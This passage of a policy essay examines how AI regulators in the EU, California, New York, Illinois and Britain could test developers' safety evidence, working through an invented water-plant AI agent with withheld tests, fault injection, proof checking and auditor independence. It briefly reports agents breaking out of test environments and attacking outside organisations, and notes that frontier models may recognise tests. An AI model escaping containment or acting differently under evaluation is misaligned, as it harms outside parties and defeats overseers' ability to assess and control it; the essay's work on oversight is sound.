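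They do mention a more encouraging precedent. Engineers have long had to build critical systems with bought-in "software of uncertain pedigree", whose development they couldn't inspect. They developed ways to use it without fully trusting it, much like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend for AI.

Much of the rest depends on designs that stay the same. Checking a reactor's protection software line by line is worth the effort if the software then runs for years with few changes. If the supplier replaces an AI model every three months, a year-long check will be out of date before it is finished. DO-178B had also been in use for nearly two decades when its successor appeared, so regulators could see how well its requirements had worked. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. Even a long record can mislead people if they use it as a reason to stop looking for hazards,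 as the Nimrod team did.

Without such a record, the FAA's choice of a first project may be the most useful example. The FAA began with a function whose mistakes a pilot can ignore, and plans to move to more critical functions as evidence accumulates. An AI developer can do the same with a single-purpose product. This is much harder with a general-purpose model, because customers can use it for critical tasks as soon as it is released.

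## How could an AI regulator test the justification?

By late 2026, the European Union and several American states had laws requiring frontier developers to disclose safety evidence. These laws barely address why a developer chose its verification methods, and an authority that receives the evidence must still judge whether it supports the claim.

### What authorities can demand

| Law or arrangement | What it provides | Must the developer explain its choice of method? |
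|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Documents, official evaluations of models, corrective measures | Partly. Companies that sign the Code justify accepting the risk, but have discretion over how much to say |
| California: SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | It describes its approach and reports results, but doesn't have to defend the approach against alternatives |
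| California: SB 813 | Standards for outside auditors | No. The auditors submit their own methods |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | Much as under SB 53 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Similar duties, with audits from 2028 | Much as under SB 53, unless the auditors ask |
| Britain: voluntary testing | Whatever access companies agree to give | No |

The European Commission has the widest powers in the table. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Under Article 92, it can ask for access to a model or its source code and do its own evaluation, either to investigate a systemic risk or because the documents don't settle whether the company is complying. Article 93 lets it request corrective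 measures, including withdrawing the model from the market.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it is presumed to comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that justification fail. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets companies decide what counts as an adequate justification. A developer could explain at length why it accepts a test result without mentioning that it could have attempted a proof.

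SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or making a materially false statement about compliance, but neither ground covers a company that honestly describes a weak test.

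SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. But no developer has to hire these auditors, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The bill's drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that legislators changed the audit from a check on whether a system meets minimum safety requirements, in an earlier draft, to a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could check those controls at the water plant without examining whether the simulated days resemble real ones.

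New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How the Illinois auditors interpret their job will determine whether they examine a company's choice of verification method. If they only check that a company follows its own framework, a company that follows a framework calling for weak tests will pass.

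In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release by agreement with the companies. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that AISI has no statutory power, and that regulators can neither require testing before a model's release nor block the release. Companies can therefore stop giving access. Anthropic gave AISI no early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, although by October AISI was again receiving major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

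The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, wants to replace this arrangement with a law. *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. It recommends a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. If the eventual law defines "substantiate" to include giving reasons for relying on a particular kind of evidence, this duty could cover the choice of method.

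### Seven steps, and the access each one needs

A regulator with adequate powers could test a justification in seven steps. The table applies them to the invented water plant, where an AI agent sets the chlorine dose. The same steps work for a frontier model, although several become harder.

| Step | Access needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match each method to its claim | The complete safety case | Safety engineering |
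| 2. Rerun the proof checker | Proof files, source code and the installed program | Formal verification |
| 3. Challenge the assumptions | The data behind the simulator, and the people who built it | Water chemistry and statistics |
| 4. Run withheld tests | The exact version of the agent in use | Statistics, and a chemist to judge the doses |
| 5. Inject faults | The monitor, sensors and pump, or a faithful copy | Control engineering |
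| 6. Look for methods changed after poor results | Dated plans, test logs, computing bills and private interviews | Auditing |
| 7. Accept, restrict or refuse | All the findings, and legal power to act on them | Judgement about acceptable risk |

An assessor can check whether the methods match the claims using only the documents, so this check should come first. The assessor writes down what each claim is about and what each result measures, and compares the two. Suppose the plant's claim is about days, but the developer counted doses, and the agent sets six doses a day. Then "3,000 tests without an error" covers only 500 days, and the upper bound on the share of days with an error is 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

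The assessor tests the proof that the gateway never passes on a dose above the hard limit by rerunning the checker on a separate computer and listing every assumption the proof uses. The list matters because some proof tools, including Lean, accept a placeholder for a missing part of a proof and give only a warning. The assessor then changes one line of the gateway so that it lets an excessive dose through. If the checker still accepts the proof, the formal property doesn't correctly express the limit. Finally, the assessor confirms that the program installed at the plant is the one the proof describes.

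If a neural-network verifier outputs only "the property holds", the assessor has no proof to check. The assessor can instead run a second verifier built by different people and search separately for counterexamples. Agreement between the verifiers is weaker evidence than a checked proof because both could contain the same mistake.

### Finding out how wrong an assumption can be

An assessor can't investigate every assumption, so it makes sense to start with those that have the least room for error. In the plant's safety case, a day when the agent makes an error has about a 6% chance of producing badly treated water. The target is at most one day of badly treated water in 10,000, so the agent can make errors on at most about 0.17% of days. The developer's tests support an upper limit of 0.1%, so the true rate could be about 1.7 times that limit before the plant misses its target.

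That margin is small. Suppose the agent errs ten times as often when rain muddies the river, and 5% of simulated days are muddy. If the plant's records show that 20% of days are muddy, an average error rate of 0.1% in the simulator becomes 0.19% at the plant, which is over the limit. The assessor needs the raw river records to discover this, because a developer's summary may omit the muddy days.

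METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had only "limited access" to information when it assessed OpenAI's o3, which made the results hard to interpret, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. An evaluator in that position should report which assumptions it couldn't check, and shouldn't treat the missing information as evidence that the system is safe.

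### Withheld tests and broken sensors

Withheld tests are cases the developer has never seen. The assessor needs fewer of them than the developer ran, because they only need to catch a figure that is badly wrong. Each test is a simulated day that takes ten minutes to run, so 300 take 50 hours. The assessor decides beforehand to reject the developer's figure if the agent makes errors on two or more of the 300 days.

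| True share of days with an error | Chance of at least one such day in 300 | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as the developer claims | 26% | 4% |
| 1%, ten times worse | 95% | 80% |

One error would be a poor reason to reject the developer's 0.1% figure, since an agent exactly as good as the developer claims would make one about a quarter of the time. Two errors would be hard to attribute to chance. A test with no errors doesn't confirm the figure, and the assessor shouldn't report that it does.

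The tests must stay secret to be useful. If the supplier runs the agent on its own computers, it can record the test questions and later use them in training. The assessor therefore needs either a copy of the agent on a separate computer or a new set of tests for each version. Even secret tests may look like tests to a frontier model, so the assessor should draw some of them from records of real use.

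Fault injection checks whether the monitor and the fallback work when something breaks. The developer has already injected 300 wrong doses, so the assessor should choose different faults, such as a sensor stuck at a normal reading, a chlorine level that drifts slowly out of range, a monitor that crashes overnight, or a valve that closes only halfway. The assessor measures the time from each fault until the tank stops emptying into the mains. The assessor also combines faults, for example by muddying the water while the main sensor is stuck. Customers should not drink water from these tests, so the plant has to divert it or provide a test rig with the same equipment.

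For an agent that can use a computer, the equivalent is to insert forbidden tool calls and disable parts of the monitor. The test environment has to be secure first, because an assessor who switches off a safeguard could cause the harm it prevents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in 2026 and attacked outside organisations.

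### Tests that nobody reported

A developer who changed methods after poor results may have left no sign of it in the safety case, so the assessor has to look elsewhere, and computing bills are a good place to start. The plant's plan calls for 3,000 simulated days, or about 500 hours of computing. If the developer paid for 1,500 hours, the team may have run the test three times and reported the best result. The extra hours could also have an innocent explanation, such as debugging the simulator, and the assessor should be able to tell which it was from the test logs.

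The assessor also compares the dated plan with the final report and asks about every difference. Private interviews with the engineers help, because they usually know which results were disappointing. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that former AI company employees told the committee that commercial pressure and contract terms can discourage staff from raising concerns. Whistleblower protections, which SB 53 includes and the committee wants in Britain, therefore help assessors as well as staff.

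### Accept, restrict or refuse

The assessor should treat evidence that a claim is false differently from a lack of evidence that it is true. If the gateway lets through a dose above the hard limit, the claim about the limit is false, and the regulator should refuse permission until the developer fixes the program. If the simulator includes too few muddy days, nobody knows whether the agent is safe in muddy water. The regulator could then let the agent run only when the river is clear, with an operator choosing the dose on other days.

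Restrictions need somebody to enforce them, and they suit some products better than others. The plant can switch to manual control within minutes, but a company that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back. The committee warns that such models are difficult to control once released. The regulator therefore has to decide about them before publication.

In November 2026, California published recommendations that include a power to stop a model in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. This standard is sensible for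 an emergency but too weak for deciding whether to allow a release, because the developer should bear the burden of proof at that stage. The recommendations aren't law and need the legislature's approval.

### Who should do the assessing?

Government assessors don't depend on the developer for income, and a law can give them access that no private firm could negotiate. They can also see secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a company may not be able to share with a contractor. But governments struggle to hire people who could earn more at an AI company. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A state assessor without enough skilled staff may accept the developer's explanations because nobody there can dispute them.

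A small team could review the documents. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about 78 working days in all, so fewer than four full-time people could do ten such reviews a year. Running the tests would take many more people.

Private auditors can expand faster than a government agency and draw on more specialities. Evaluation guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list expertise ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But the company being assessed usually pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's register of AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful so that companies will let them back in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,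 Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" at a state hearing.

SB 813 forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on the result, but lets the developer pay them at market rates. An auditor who refuses too many models can therefore still lose future contracts. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. California's recommendations include licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them to companies. Assignment addresses the problem more directly, because a common fund does little good if the developer still chooses the auditor.

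Embedded evaluators work inside the company while it builds the model. They can see a poor result on the day it arrives, so they are the best placed to notice that someone has changed the method. They can also start before the model is finished, so their work needn't delay a release as much. Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside frontier companies, and Anthropic has committed to embedded outside evaluators. But people who share an office with the developers, and perhaps hope to work for them, may come to share their view of which risks matter. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, as would having a separate team make the final decision.

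A regulator could combine these arrangements by having embedded evaluators collect evidence, assigned auditors repeat the technical work, and public officials decide. The Commons committee proposes a similar division, in which ministers set the acceptable level of risk, AISI supplies technical advice and the new regulator enforces the rules. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A second group might catch the first group's mistakes, but only if it judges the evidence for itself.

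### Goals or prescribed methods?

A goal-based rule sets the level of safety and lets the developer choose how to demonstrate it. That suits a technology whose best verification method may change within a year. It also lets the water plant use a proof for the gateway and tests for the agent. In a related argument for disclosure laws, AEI says that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The risk is that each company sets a goal it can meet. The Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

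Prescribed methods make results easier to compare and make it harder for developers to pick a convenient test. A regulator with few staff can at least check whether the developer ran the required 3,000 cases. But developers would learn to pass the required tests, and a list of tests written for chatbots might miss the dangers of agents. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. Both could be right, since a law can force a company to run a serious test without making it look for problems that the test misses.

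Industry can influence either kind of rule. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors have a motive to point out one another's weak methods, but they also share an interest in cheap tests. A House of Lords committee warned in February 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). Expensive requirements can also help large companies, because small competitors may not be able to afford them.

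A company can also gain legal protection from an assessment. An early version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change removes much of the incentive to find the most lenient auditor, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

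Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and colleagues take a middle position in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would verify their claims. The researchers concede that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until it does, the state would have to take most of what companies disclose on trust. The list of contributors also shows how small the pool of experts is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives SB 53 reports. They moved after finishing their work on the report, so this isn't evidence of bias in it, but a regulator needs rules for such moves.

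### A public list of safety choices

Martino Lena proposes that the EU specify where companies must justify their decisions, without prescribing their methods. The Commission's AI Office would keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where someone must make a judgement that better science can't settle. Each company would record its decision at every point, along with the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies and ask why one regularly chooses differently from the rest.

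One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so the testers couldn't tell whether it was able to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 20 of 200 dangerous tasks, fails 120 and refuses 60. Its success rate is 10% if refusals count as failures, 14% if the testers leave them out, and 40% if they count as successes.

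OpenAI's choice is cautious for a claim that the model lacks an ability, because it risks overestimating the ability rather than missing it. For a claim that the model's safeguards work, the testers would have to count refusals separately, since the safeguards are supposed to produce refusals. A regulator who sees only a final percentage can't tell which rule the testers used, or whether they chose it before seeing the results.

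Under the taxonomy, every company would give the kind of reason that AMLAS calls for in a single safety case, in a form that makes companies easier to compare. But the reasons wouldn't have to be good, and a company could fill every entry with the same cautious phrases. The Office would still have to challenge weak answers, using its existing powers to demand documents and evaluate models. The proposal also needs a way to handle choices that nobody thought to list, such as a new kind of test. Asking companies to report any important judgement that the list omits would be a start.

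### What should stay secret?

Full disclosure lets people who have no contract with the developer find mistakes. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work, which would also make it harder for a lenient auditor to keep a good reputation. But publishing everything could reveal how to make a weapon or get past a safeguard, and publishing withheld tests would ruin them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and may write less down if they expect competitors to read it.

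Most of the seven steps don't require publication. The regulator needs the source code, the computing bills and the failed test runs, but the public can learn a lot from the claim, the method, the number of tests and failures, and the assumptions. The regulator can publish the withheld tests once it has replaced them. When testing for a dangerous ability, it can publish the number of tasks and the scoring rule without the tasks.

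A company can hide an embarrassing result by calling it a secret. SB 813 lets auditors remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents in their annual reports to the state. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years, but the law doesn't expressly give the state agency a right to read it. California's new recommendations would have auditors give regulators their unredacted findings. An official could then check whether a blacked-out paragraph contains cyberattack instructions or the results of a test the model failed.
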